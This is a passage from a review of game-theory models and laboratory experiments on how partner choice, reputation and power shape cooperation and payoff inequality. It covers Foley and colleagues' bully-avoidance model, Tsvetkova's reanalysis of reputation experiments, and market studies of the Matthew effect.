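Agents also differ in how they move through the ranks. Foley and colleagues show one example run, at f = 0.8, in which agents spent close to 5% of their time in each of the 20 ranks. Some swung between the extremes, while others moved mostly among the middle ranks. An agent could reach the top rank only from the bottom rank, where it had the most visitors.

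Foley and colleagues also leave unclear how long past winnings count towards rank. They rank agents by cumulative payoffs, but they mention discounting only in passing and give no separate formula for it. If payoffs fade by 1% a round, as the learning weights do, anything earned before the previous re-ranking has almost no effect on rank. If payoffs never fade, an isolated bully still falls behind, because it earns about 0.4 points a round less than the average agent, but it would take about 2,500 rounds to lose a lead of 1,000 points.

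The two versions with partner choice also differ in how closely payoffs follow cooperative behaviour. When ranks are fixed, bullies end up with the lowest payoffs, so agents do better by cooperating. When ranks change, aggressive and deferential behaviour coexist throughout, but every agent keeps switching between them and all finish with similar payoffs.

### How quickly agents change partners

Avoidance can protect the host-guest convention even if agents are very slow to update whom they visit. With such slow updating, fixed ranks and f = 0.7, about 98% of interactions still followed the convention. At f = 0.8, the convention survived even when agents learned whom to visit 100,000 times more slowly than they learned how to behave.

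Taking power away from an aggressive host depends much more on how quickly agents' past experiences of it fade. To test this, Foley and colleagues made experiences of hosts fade by 0.1% or 0.01% a round instead of 1%, while experiences of strategies faded at the usual rate. A good experience with a host then takes about 690 or 6,900 rounds to lose half its influence, instead of 69. A popular host that turns aggressive can therefore keep attracting visitors because of its past behavior.

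Cycles took much longer under these conditions. At f = 0.4, 2.5% of runs had cycles longer than the full million rounds when partner learning was ten times slower, and 25% did when it was a hundred times slower. At f = 0.7, only 1% did, even at the slowest speed. Cycles were also somewhat longer in larger populations.

Foley and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the rich get richer in real societies where people are, in principle, free to change partners. If people change partners slowly, or power brings only a small advantage, the cycle may be too long to matter. They do not test this idea on real data, and most of their simulation runs still had cycles shorter than a million rounds. But someone who observed only part of such a cycle could easily mistake a temporary leader for a permanent one.

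### What could keep a bully in power

In a later model from *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* (Dubois, 2024), 18 animals with high, intermediate or low fighting ability can form and break ties. Here too the strongest ended up isolated, with the fewest ties, particularly when animals could not easily judge an opponent's strength and fights were moderately costly. When fights cost a lot compared with the prize, the strong did not always fight, and weaker animals could benefit from staying in contact with them. The model supports the claim that others avoid aggressive agents, but it does not test whether those agents then lose power, because fighting ability never changes.

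Aggressive agents' loss of power depends on weak agents being able to gain it. In the model of Foley and colleagues, even an exploited host earns 0.4 per visitor, which is how it rises. When they subtracted a fixed amount of 0.4 or more from every interaction in calculating ranks, giving way to visitors no longer helped a host to rise, and random changes in rank replaced the cycles, although the host-guest convention survived. With Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, an exploited cooperator earns 0, so it would gain nothing from being popular with exploiters. The cycle may therefore not occur where exploited agents earn nothing.

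Agents in the model also earn all their income from interactions. A bully with savings, land or customers elsewhere could go without visitors for much longer. But real bullies may have less access to victims than those in the model, where hosts have to accept every visitor. If both agents had to agree to a tie, as in the model of Hanaki and colleagues, an isolated bully could also lose its remaining income.

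Foley and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes bullies cannot put obstacles in the way of others. Even a small obstacle can matter. Perret and Currie (2023), in *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality*, modelled neighbouring communities, each with a leader who takes a share of what the members produce. Members can threaten to move to the neighbouring community where they would keep the most, but moving costs them a share c of what they would receive there. A leader therefore leaves its members just enough to make them stay:

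$$\text{share left to members} = (1-c)\times\text{best share offered by a neighbour}$$

If moving is free, every leader has to match the most generous neighbour, and inequality falls to its lowest level. If moving costs 2.5%, a leader whose most generous neighbour lets members keep 90% only has to let them keep about 88%. The neighbours can then lower their own offers, and after almost 1,000 rounds of this, leaders take nearly everything.

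Random mistakes by leaders slow this process or partly reverse it. A leader can take more only when all its neighbours have become less generous, but must take less as soon as one of them becomes more generous. Unlike the bullies in *Avoiding the bullies*, leaders in this model adjust their demands to keep others from leaving. An agent that takes slightly less than the amount that would drive its partners away may never be isolated.

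Players may also differ in their freedom to leave. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion readily emerges once players differ in strategic power. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, cite that experiment as one where players differed in their ability to choose partners. If only the stronger players can choose their partners, partner choice may increase their advantage.

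In their own model, Colnaghi and colleagues examined what power does when nobody can choose. Pairs meet repeatedly, and each agent either plays Tit for Tat or always defects. Powerful agents can give a benefit of (1 + α)b, while weak ones can give only (1 − α)b, at the same cost c. A powerful agent thus gets less out of cooperating and has more reason to defect. Their equations imply that cooperation between a strong and a weak agent can last only if the chance δ of another round satisfies

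$$\delta > \frac{c}{(1-\alpha)\,b}$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can last only if δ exceeds 1/3 when the two are equally powerful, or 2/3 when α is 0.5. Once α reaches 2/3, cooperation cannot last however often they meet. Power here means the ability to give more, not to win fights, but in both models unequal power undermines cooperation among agents who cannot leave.

Leaders can also become permanent when everybody is free to leave. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) simulates 50 agents who exchange status, a measure that combines wealth, prestige and influence. Each agent maintains three ties of its own choosing and occasionally replaces the least valuable with a tie to a random agent. No agent can coerce another. In each tie, the agent who was chosen receives a share q of the status exchanged,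 and the agent who chose receives the rest.

With q at 0.532, there was one leader 98% of the time, but leaders lasted on average only about 7,000 of the two million steps before another replaced them. At somewhat higher values of q, one or two leaders stayed permanently. In the model of Foley and colleagues, a visitor who loses to a bully gets nothing, so it has good reason to go elsewhere. By contrast, a tie to a high-status leader can be worth more than a tie to an equal, even if the leader takes the larger share.

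Movement can even help aggressive agents if they move too. In the hawk-dove model in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, small groups kept the share of hawks well below the 75% expected from the payoffs alone. But as more agents left the groups they were born in, hawks could exploit doves more easily, and their share rose towards 75%. This movement spreads hawks among new victims, whereas the agents in *Avoiding the bullies* use what they have learned to choose whom to visit.

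*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) also suggests that agents' memory of their partners matters. It models a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network where agents choose how many partners to keep and how widely to search for new ones. When agents gave more weight to their own history with each partner, average payoffs rose, harm became less common and payoffs became less unequal. Ties that fail to produce mutual cooperation yield a net loss, so agents who remember how partners treated them can reserve their limited number of ties for those who reciprocate.

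## Whether reputation evens out payoffs in simulated and human networks

In Foley and colleagues' simulations, payoffs evened out over a long run even though agents shared no information about one another. Reputation might even them out faster, but shutting defectors out also creates a poor minority, which makes payoffs less equal. Tsvetkova examined both effects, first in a simulation and then in data from experiments with people.

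### A simulation with three types of agent

The simulation has 100 agents of three fixed types. Persistent defectors always defect, and altruists always cooperate. Conditional cooperators cooperate in the first period with a probability equal to the share of altruists, and after that they cooperate if at least half of their partners did so in the previous period. The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 8, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0 for 100 periods, with two partners each on average. They make mistakes in 0.5% of actions.

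Partners change in one of two ways. Under random rewiring, everyone is placed in a new network every period. Under partner choice, each agent can replace one defecting partner per period. Either agent can end a tie, but both must agree to form one, and no agent takes on more partners once it has four. Without reputation, agents look for replacements at random. With reputation, everyone knows what everyone else did in the previous period, and agents consider only those who cooperated.

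Tsvetkova also assumes that reputation raises conditional cooperators' initial willingness to cooperate by ten percentage points, because people in experiments cooperate more when others can see their record. Some of reputation's effect in the model therefore comes from this assumption, not from penalties.

She ran 1,000 simulations for each mix of types. Under random rewiring, the Gini coefficient was already low without reputation, and reputation lowered it further because conditional cooperators could punish an agent for its last defection even if they had never met it. Under partner choice, the result depended on the mix. Without reputation, payoffs became more unequal as the share of altruists grew, because defectors could keep exploiting them. With reputation, payoffs became more unequal as the share of persistent defectors grew, because the other agents could isolate them completely.

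Correspondence improved in almost every mix. With partner choice, cooperators did well and defectors did badly. With random rewiring, defectors usually still earned higher payoffs than cooperators, and reputation only narrowed their advantage.

### How isolating defectors can raise the Gini coefficient

A simplified population with Tsvetkova's payoffs shows how rewards can become both less equal and fairer. Suppose 80% of agents always cooperate and 20% always defect. If they all mix freely, a cooperator averages 4 points a period and a defector 6.8, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.10. If cooperators then refuse all contact with defectors, the defectors earn nothing, the cooperators earn 5 each, and the Gini coefficient doubles to 0.20. The correlation between cooperation and payoff goes from −1 to +1.

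The table gives the Gini coefficient for other shares of defectors, and for the case in which defectors can still deal with each other.

| Share of defectors | Everyone mixes | Defectors meet only each other | Defectors have no partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The highest income falls in every row, for instance from 6.8 to 5 when 20% of agents defect. The Gini coefficient is higher because of poverty at the bottom, not because anyone has a growing lead. Agents in Tsvetkova's model never change type, so the model cannot show whether reputation deters defection or lets several strategies coexist.

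The model also averages each agent's payoff over its partners, so a cooperator with three cooperating partners earns the same 5 points as a cooperator with one. In a group of cooperators where half have one partner and half have three, the Gini coefficient would be 0 with averaged payoffs but 0.25 with summed payoffs. Averaging therefore hides any advantage of having more partners. It also hides much of the penalty for defecting, because a defector that loses three of its four cooperating partners still earns 8 points a period. Tsvetkova reports similar patterns with a different payoff rule, but the limit on the number of partners still prevents large hubs from forming.

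### What nine experiments found

For evidence from people, Tsvetkova searched for experiments in which groups of at least ten repeatedly played a cooperation game and researchers varied how much participants could see of each other's past actions. She identified ten and obtained data for nine. She left out studies of gossip and subjective ratings, so any records participants saw were accurate, and the results don't apply directly to systems in which people can lie about one another.

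Nobody had designed these experiments to measure inequality, and most had too few groups to give a clear answer on their own. She therefore used a sign test, comparing each condition that had extra information with its control and counting how often the difference went in a given direction. If information had no effect, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way.

| Effect of information | How partners changed | Comparisons | p-value |
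|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion fell | Random matching | 7 of 8 | 0.035 |
| Dispersion rose | Partner choice | 10 of 23 | 0.678 |
| Correspondence improved | Random matching | 6 of 8 | 0.145 |
| Correspondence improved | Partner choice, without eight comparisons | 12 of 15 | 0.018 |

The p-value for dispersion under partner choice is two-sided, because she tested for an effect in either direction. The others are one-sided.

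Under random matching, payoff dispersion fell as the model predicts, but the evidence is weak. If one more comparison had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 0.145. Some comparisons also share a control group. In two versions of a helping game, for example, she compared two kinds of record with the same groups without records, so these comparisons are not independent. The sign test also ignores the size of each difference, so it does not show how much more equal payoffs became.

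Under partner choice, dispersion rose about as often as it fell. The eight comparisons missing from the last row of the table come from experiments in which more than 95% of choices were cooperative, so payoffs hardly varied. Leaving them out doesn't change the result for dispersion, which rose in eight of the other 15 comparisons. (The paper prints 13, but its p-value of 0.999 fits 15.)

The result for correspondence is significant only with the exclusion. The exclusion is well justified, because a correlation between cooperation and payoff means little when almost everyone cooperates. But it also selects the data according to how participants behaved, which makes the p-value of 0.018 less reliable than it looks.

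Information significantly increased dispersion under partner choice in only one experiment, published by Cuesta and colleagues in 2015. Its 243 participants played in groups of 17 to 25 and could see either none of the others' past actions or each player's last one, three or five. A cooperator earned 7 points from each partner who cooperated, and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a partner who defected.

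Tsvetkova traces the exception to two features of this design. Participants without records did not know even which of their own partners had defected, and cooperators lost nothing by keeping a tie to a defector. Without records, participants had no reliable way to exclude defectors and little reason to try, and they formed about 85% of all possible ties. With records, they formed only about 60% and rejected more of the defectors, so incomes became more unequal. Incomes were also more closely related to how much participants cooperated. This experiment compares knowing something about partners with knowing nothing, whereas most of the other experiments add reputation to what participants already know first-hand.

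Only one of the nine experiments varied both the information and the way partners changed, so the contrast between random matching and partner choice rests mainly on comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. In the experiments with partner choice, both sides chose and faced the same decision, and most participants had similar numbers of partners. Tsvetkova warns that markets may work differently, since many buyers can choose the same few sellers, and Frey and van de Rijt found that reputation can create lasting inequality in markets.

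### When nobody can leave

Being able to change partners seems to affect inequality more consistently than being able to see others' records. Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, had earlier applied the same method to 33 experiments. Payoffs were more unequal in fixed networks than in randomly rewired ones in all seven comparisons (p = 0.008). They were also more unequal in fixed networks than in networks with partner choice in 14 of 20 comparisons (p = 0.058), or 22 of 28 (p = 0.002) with results from another published study included. Reputation raised inequality in nine of 15 comparisons, close to what chance would produce (p = 0.304).

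Tsvetkova and her co-authors suggest that defectors in fixed networks can keep exploiting cooperators, who cannot leave. Clusters of cooperators may also earn more than everyone else. The team's count for reputation combined fixed networks, random matching and partner choice. Combining them could have concealed effects in opposite directions, so the later reanalysis separated random matching from partner choice.

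Letting participants punish each other directly raised payoff inequality in ten of 11 comparisons (p = 0.006). Participants lost points when they punished someone, and poorer participants punished more in all 11 conditions with punishment, although one can't tell from the data whether punishing made them poor.

The highest Gini coefficient in the 2018 data was 0.34, lower than the Gini coefficient for wealth in any country. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that participants could not invest their winnings. These experiments can therefore show whether inequality arises, but not whether people who get ahead can use their winnings to get further ahead.

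They were also short, and an early gap may later close. *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions* (Kejriwal and Luo, 2025) simulated up to 1,000 iterations on fixed networks with the structure of three real ones, each with about 4,000 to 6,000 members: Facebook users, physicists who had co-written papers, and Bitcoin traders. Every agent started with 100 points and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a randomly chosen neighbour in each iteration. A defector took 3 points from a cooperator. Two cooperators received 1 point each from a central bank, while two defectors lost 2 points each to the bank. An agent with no points left could not play again.

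Some agents always cooperated, some always defected and some chose at random. The rest copied whatever their opponent had last done to anyone, so they used reputation as well as first-hand experience. Kejriwal and Luo call this strategy tit for tat, although it differs from Axelrod's.

In most cases the Gini coefficient peaked after about 100 iterations and then fell. Kejriwal and Luo note that if they had stopped after 100 or 200 iterations, they might have concluded that inequality always grows. The next table gives the final values on the Facebook network for four mixes of strategies. In each mix, another 25% of agents chose at random.

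| Defectors | Cooperators | Tit for tat | Gini, bank starts empty | Gini, unlimited bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.13 | 0.52 |

With few defectors and an unlimited bank, the Gini coefficient fell briefly after its peak and then kept rising, because pairs of cooperators could collect from the bank indefinitely. Cooperation can thus increase inequality when some agents have much better access to its rewards than others. The low values in the second row may mean that agents became equally poor, since each mutual defection takes 4 points out of the network.

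Kejriwal and Luo call the rising cases "runaway inequality". In these cases, leads grow mostly at a steady rate, because an agent's balance does not affect what it wins in the next game unless the agent or its opponent has almost nothing left. They are therefore not runaway advantages in the sense used earlier.

An agent's position in the network strongly affected inequality. In a second set of simulations, Kejriwal and Luo gave one strategy to most of the best-connected third of agents, another to most of the middle third and another to most of the rest. With an unlimited bank, the average final Gini coefficient on the Facebook network was 0.52, compared with 0.21 when they assigned strategies at random. Well-connected agents play more often because more neighbours can pick them as opponents. In Tsvetkova's model, averaging payoffs would remove this advantage.

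Kejriwal and Luo did not compare populations with and without third-party information, so their simulations do not isolate the effect of reputation. The timing of the peak also depends on their setup, and they suspect it would change with the starting balance.

### Partner choice with first-hand experience only

Agents in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) can leave their partners, but they know only how each partner has treated them. Because they have no access to gossip or ratings, reputation cannot be the cause if payoffs become more equal in this model.

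Each agent has a fixed level of agreeableness A between 0 and 1, which is its chance of cooperating with a partner it has never met. After that, the chance also depends on how often the partner has cooperated with it (n_C) or defected against it (n_D):

$$p = \beta A + (1-\beta)\,\frac{n_C + A/2}{n_C + n_D + 1/2}$$

The weight β determines how much an agent follows its own disposition instead of its experience with the partner. The first two rows of the table show the formula's results for an agent with A = 0.5. The third row gives the simulated correlation between agreeableness and total payoff after 300 turns, in populations of 100 agents with a balanced mix of traits.

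| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a partner that cooperated twice | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| Cooperates with a partner that defected twice | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Correlation of agreeableness with payoff | +0.72 | +0.24 | −0.75 |

More agreeable agents ended up richer than less agreeable ones when agents relied mostly on experience, but poorer when they relied mostly on disposition. At β = 0.5, agreeable agents did worse at first and moved ahead only after about 43 turns on average. At β = 0.8, they did not move ahead within the 300 turns in any population.

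Agents also cut ties, but only once they have more than 80% of the number of partners they want, which ranges from one to ten. They are then likelier to drop partners with a high risk score:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{2n_D}{2n_D + n_C + 1}$$

A partner that has cooperated three times and defected once scores 0.33, while one that has cooperated once and defected three times scores 0.75. Defections count double because, with Axelrod's payoffs and a deduction of 2 points per tie each turn, an exploited cooperator loses 2 points, while mutual cooperation gains each partner only 1. An agent never cuts a partner that has never defected, and it keeps even a constant defector if it has too few partners to consider cutting any.

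This rule for cutting ties is the same for every value of β, but at β = 0.8 it was not enough to prevent less agreeable agents from winning. In this model, preventing that also required agents to stop cooperating with partners that had exploited them. A stricter rule might have worked better, since agents here often keep bad partners.

Across the conditions in which agents gained on average, lowering β from 1 to 0 reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.43 to 0.27, and the share of agents that ended with a net loss from 11.8% to 1.5%. (Payoffs here can be negative, so the paper uses an adjusted Gini coefficient, and the figures are not directly comparable with Tsvetkova's.)

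The effect on inequality varied. Among 100 mostly agreeable agents, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the average payoff from 903 to 1,012 but also slightly raised the Gini coefficient, from 0.135 to 0.153. Among 100 mostly disagreeable agents with β at 0.5, experience did not prevent losses. Every agent ended with a loss, averaging 382 points, and agents that sought more partners did worse because most of their ties lost them points.

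All these results assume that agents never forget a defection and never misread one. The paper also tested only one set of payoffs.

Experiments with people likewise show that partner choice can reward cooperators without reputation. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) used a questionnaire to classify people as prosocial or egoistic, on average 26 days before the experiment. They then placed 360 of them in networks of 12 that were all prosocial, all egoistic or half of each. Participants started with three partners and played 12 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing separately for each partner whether to cooperate. Every group played once in a fixed network and once in a network that could change.

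In the changing networks, participants could drop one partner after each round and receive a random replacement they had never met. They learned nothing about the new partner's past. A participant dropped by a partner got no replacement. Participants dropped 15% of partners who cooperated and 41% of those who defected.

By the end, prosocials in mixed networks had gained an average of 0.48 ties, while egoists had lost 0.36. Prosocials' relationships also lasted almost one round longer. Their more frequent cooperation accounted for this difference, so partners seem to have responded only to how they behaved. The freedom to change partners significantly raised prosocials' earnings but not egoists'.

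Inequality rose over time in the mixed networks that could change and stayed stable in the fixed ones, because prosocials earned more. As in Tsvetkova's simulation, payoffs became less equal because cooperators did better, but here this happened without reputation.

This is the opposite of the usual pattern in the 2018 reanalysis, where fixed networks were more unequal. One likely reason is that participants in this experiment earned points from every tie and could not replace a partner who left them, so losing a partner directly reduced their income.

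The threat of losing partners may have changed egoists' behaviour less than prosocials'. Letting partners change significantly increased cooperation among prosocials, with estimates of 0.98 and 1.01 on a log-odds scale. The estimates for egoists were 0.65 and 0.60, and neither was significant. Both are still positive, so the experiment does not show that egoists ignored the threat. Melamed and colleagues find that prosocials themselves needed the option to leave. In fixed networks, one early defection often led two prosocials to keep retaliating, and such cycles were 75% less likely when partners could change.

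People may also choose partners for their wealth. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 1,080 participants, in which people sought out wealthier partners and cooperated more with them to keep the connection. A defector who has already become rich might therefore keep partners that a poorer defector would lose.

Making wealth visible can narrow the gap. In *Inequality and fairness with heterogeneous endowments*, Tsvetkova, Vuculescu and colleagues (2022) gave participants different amounts of resources and let them choose whom to share with. Final outcomes were more equal when participants could see how well the others were doing. But participants could not reinvest what they received, so wealth could not produce more wealth.

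### Do cooperators gain friends?

Participants in these experiments chose partners to earn points. In daily life, people have other reasons for choosing companions, and cooperation may matter less. In *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship*, Samu, Piras and colleagues (2025) tested this with 420 pupils in 20 primary school classes in northern Italy. The pupils' median age was 10, and the analysis includes 405 of them.

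The pupils played three games with anonymous classmates for cinema tickets. In a public goods game, groups of four could contribute to a pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. In a dictator game, each pupil could give any part of 100 tokens to a classmate. On average they gave about 31, and roughly a tenth gave nothing. The third game was a trust game like the one Majewski and Giardini simulated.

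Pupils also rated their classmates at the time of the games, in late 2017, and again in May 2018. Samu and colleagues counted a friendship when a pupil called a classmate a "good friend", and a negative tie when a pupil called a classmate unpleasant or not a friend, or said they would not sit next to one. Most of the negative ties came from pupils who would not sit next to a classmate.

They then modelled how ties changed between the two surveys, controlling for gender, school marks, popularity and the tendency to return a friendship. More cooperative or generous pupils were no more likely to gain or keep friends, in any of the games. Selfish pupils were no more likely to attract negative ties. Pupils also didn't prefer friends who had made similar choices.

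However, pupils who gave different amounts in the dictator game were more likely to have a negative tie with each other. By the study's estimate, the odds of forming or keeping one were about 22% higher for the most dissimilar pair in a class than for two pupils who gave the same amount. Generous and selfish pupils avoided each other, but selfish pupils were not less liked overall. If pupils get help from their friends, selfish pupils would lose little from this avoidance as long as they had other selfish classmates to turn to.

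Even this result is uncertain. It was the only significant one (p = 0.015) among 16 main tests, and about one test in 20 reaches p < 0.05 by chance. The other games did not confirm it, and one result from the public goods game points the other way, with cooperative pupils more likely to have negative ties with other cooperative pupils.

Samu and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier school studies found that prosocial children gain more friends. Those studies mostly relied on what children said about themselves, while theirs used choices with real rewards. But the rewards were small and depended on pupils' rank within their class, which may have encouraged competition. The classes also had established friendships, so pupils may have acted on what they already knew about each other.

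The games were anonymous, so nobody could reward or avoid a classmate for a particular choice. A penalty could appear only if pupils who were selfish in the games also behaved selfishly in class, where others could see it. The study therefore tests whether a generous disposition brings friends, but not how children treat someone they know has cheated.

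## How reputation and partner choice can concentrate rewards

Reputation can also widen the gaps in rewards between agents who all behave well. A good reputation attracts partners, partners bring chances to succeed, and success improves the reputation. An agent that nobody has worked with yet has had no chance to prove itself, even if it would have been just as reliable. The same feedback may protect a defector that was already successful and well regarded when it defected.

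### The Matthew effect in science

Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who already have much receive more. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) separates two parts of his argument. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, outsiders can't see who did what and tend to assume that the famous author did the important work, so the unknown author gets less credit. The famous name also draws more readers, which can help the unknown author, but Merton was mainly concerned with the lost credit.

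*Structural Inequality in Collaboration Networks* (Ventura, 2022) reviews several studies that are consistent with the idea that success breeds success. Publication counts become more unequal as scientists age, and citations depend partly on how well known an author already is. Scientists who win a grant early in their careers are more likely to win later ones than equally qualified peers. The grant result is the most persuasive because it compares similar people. Career records alone cannot show the effect, because fixed differences in talent can produce the same statistics, as Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved.

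### The value of a first sale

Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, avoided the problem by setting up laboratory markets in which no seller had better goods or lower prices than another. They put 336 people into groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, one buyer either trusted a seller or stayed out of the market, and a trusted seller then honoured or abused that trust.

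| | Buyer's points | Chosen seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer trusts nobody | 30 | – |
| Seller honours trust | 50 | 50 |
| Seller abuses trust | 0 | 80 or 100 |

Everyone else received 30 points. The game ended after each round with a probability of 1/6, so it lasted six rounds on average.

With these payoffs, a buyer gains from trusting a seller only if the seller is more than 60% likely to be honest. Suppose buyers think that an untried seller is 65% likely to be honest, and that a seller who has honoured trust once is 75% likely. Every buyer should then choose the second seller, so a slight edge in reputation is enough to win all the trade.

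Frey and van de Rijt found that when the seller in the last transaction buyers could see had been honest, they chose that seller again 59% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Once a seller had been chosen five or more times in a row, the next buyer always chose that seller too. In another version of the experiment, sellers gained nothing by abusing trust, so buyers had little to fear. Buyers then chose the same seller only 17% of the time, which suggests that they had been avoiding risk and not just copying each other.

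Some buyers saw only the results of their own turns, some shared results with one other buyer, and some saw everything. Trade became more unequal as buyers saw more, but buyers and sellers completed more honest deals.

Much of the sellers' success depended on who happened to try them first, rather than on how honest they were. In some groups, buyers shared results in pairs. If some sellers were popular because they were more honest, both pairs should have favoured them, but in many cases a seller whom one pair often chose got no business from the other. Buyers also disagreed significantly more with those outside their pair than with their partner (p = 0.007).

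An honest seller earned 20 more points in a round with a sale than in a round without one, and each sale made the next more likely. This advantage reinforces itself at first, then holds steady once buyers always return. The games were too short to show how long such a lead would last in a real market.

Concentrated trade also gives the favoured seller a strong reason to stay honest, because it makes the reputational penalty for cheating larger. Five more rounds follow on average, so a seller who expects to make every later sale would lose 100 points by cheating and gain only 30 or 50. If buyers spread their purchases evenly over the four sellers, each seller could expect only 25 extra points from later sales, less than the gain from cheating.

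Frey and van de Rijt suspect that newcomers face greater obstacles outside the laboratory, where an established seller can use past profits to undercut them. Buyers may also miss better sellers whom nobody has tried. The first sale may be especially hard to get for people who already face discrimination. Ethnic disadvantages on online platforms are smaller among users with ratings than among those without. Kas, Corten and van de Rijt (2022), in *The role of reputation systems in digital discrimination*, argue that it may be premature to conclude from this, as some researchers have, that ratings are a remedy. The comparison doesn't show who manages to get a rating in the first place.

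### Mistaking wealth for generosity

Buyers in that experiment judged sellers by their conduct, but people may also give an agent credit for conduct that only its wealth made possible. Hackel and Zaki (2018), in *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, tested this by giving participants different amounts of money at random and letting them share it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*, wealthy givers had 200 points and poorer ones 60, and both could share either 20% or 50%. Other participants chose which givers to deal with, and saw how much each giver had and shared.

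A wealthy giver who shares 20% hands over 40 points, while a poorer one who shares half hands over only 30. Anyone who looks only at the amounts will think better of the first. When recipients unexpectedly got the chance to give something back, they gave more to those who had shared half. But they also gave more to wealthy givers than to poorer ones who had shared the same percentage. They had the same number of points to divide with each giver, so they had no strategic reason to favour the rich.

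In a second experiment, recipients rated givers from one to five stars to guide future investors. Among givers who never shared half, the wealthier ones were rated 0.8 stars higher on average. Investors then chose the top-rated giver 93% of the time, so a modest difference in reputation led to a large difference in income, as in the market with four sellers.

Hackel and Zaki explain the results with a reinforcement learning model, in which people learn about others from the rewards they receive. Participants who learned mainly from amounts of money rather than generosity also favoured wealthy givers most. If the bias extends to wealth gained by cheating, a rich defector could build a good reputation by giving away a small share of its gains. The experiments did not test this, because nobody had cheated to become wealthy.

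Seeing other people's wealth can widen gaps in networks too. *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks* reports an experiment with 1,462 participants whose initial wealth had a Gini coefficient of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. When initial wealth was more unequal, final wealth was more unequal if participants could see their neighbours' wealth than if they could not. Visible wealth also reduced cooperation, the number of ties and total wealth. In the sharing experiment by Tsvetkova, Vuculescu and colleagues, however, visible outcomes led to more equality, possibly because participants were deciding whom to give to and could use the information to help those with less.

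### When the most valuable partners choose each other

Recipients in Hackel and Zaki's surprise task gained nothing by favouring the rich, but a partner with more resources is often more valuable. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people can choose such partners. Its 336 participants played in groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, two partners each decided how much of their endowment to put into a joint pot. The computer multiplied each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divided the total equally between the two.

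Each group had two participants of each of four types. For each type, the table shows how much a participant who contributes everything is worth to a partner, and how much of their endowment a participant of the most valuable type would have to contribute to be worth the same.

| Endowment | Productivity | Value to a partner | Equivalent contribution from the most valuable type |
|---|---|---|---|
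| 75 | 1.7 | 63.75 | 100% |
| 75 | 1.3 | 48.75 | 76% |
| 25 | 1.7 | 21.25 | 33% |
| 25 | 1.3 | 16.25 | 25% |

A participant of the least valuable type who contributes their whole endowment is worth no more than one of the most valuable type who contributes a quarter of theirs.

In half of the groups, participants met every type equally often. In the other half, they ranked the types before each round, and the computer paired people whose preferences matched as closely as possible. About 65% of first choices were for the most valuable type. Participants of that type played with each other in 73% of rounds, and these pairings lasted almost ten rounds on average. Participants of the least valuable type ranked their own type first in only 17% of rounds, but they played with each other in 67% because no other type wanted them as partners.

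| | Starting position | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most valuable type | 38% | 33.6% | 51.8% |
| Share of the least valuable type | 12% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Sorting into similar pairs can produce much of this gap without any defection. If everyone contributed their full endowment and met all types equally often, the most valuable type would earn about 101 units a round and the least valuable about 54. If everyone met only their own type, they would earn 127.5 and 32.5. The group's total income would be the same, but the Gini coefficient would double from 0.14 to 0.28. Total earnings in the experiment also did not differ detectably between the two conditions. The gap grew further because participants with a choice of partner contributed 71% of their endowment when paired with the most valuable type, but only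 51% with the least valuable.

Penalising defection does little for participants with 25 units and low productivity. Defectors who lose partners can win some back by cooperating, but these participants may already be contributing everything they have and still be unattractive partners.

Such a participant also has little power to penalise others. Someone with 75 units and a productivity of 1.3 who contributes everything gets back only 48.75, a loss of 26.25. The poorest type of partner can provide at most 16.25 in return, so the threat of losing that partner's cooperation does not deter defection, however many rounds remain. *Social dilemmas among unequals* examines when players with unequal endowments can sustain full cooperation in a repeated game.

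Stallen and colleagues tested partner choice without individual reputations, so participants knew a partner's type in advance but not how that person had behaved before. The researchers suggest that a visible record of past behavior might let cooperative people make up for some of their disadvantages. Judging by the table of values, that would be hard for the poorest type. Sorting at the extremes was stronger in the 16 groups recruited through Leiden University than in the five recruited through an online platform.

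### Unequal credit from position alone

Agents with the same abilities and resources can also receive unequal rewards because some have more collaborators. In Ventura's model, two scientists divide the credit for each joint project. Each demands a low share L, half, or a high share H = 1 − L. If the two demands add up to no more than 1, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the collaboration fails and both get nothing. A scientist makes the same demand of all collaborators, and occasionally switches to whichever demand would have earned the most in the previous round.

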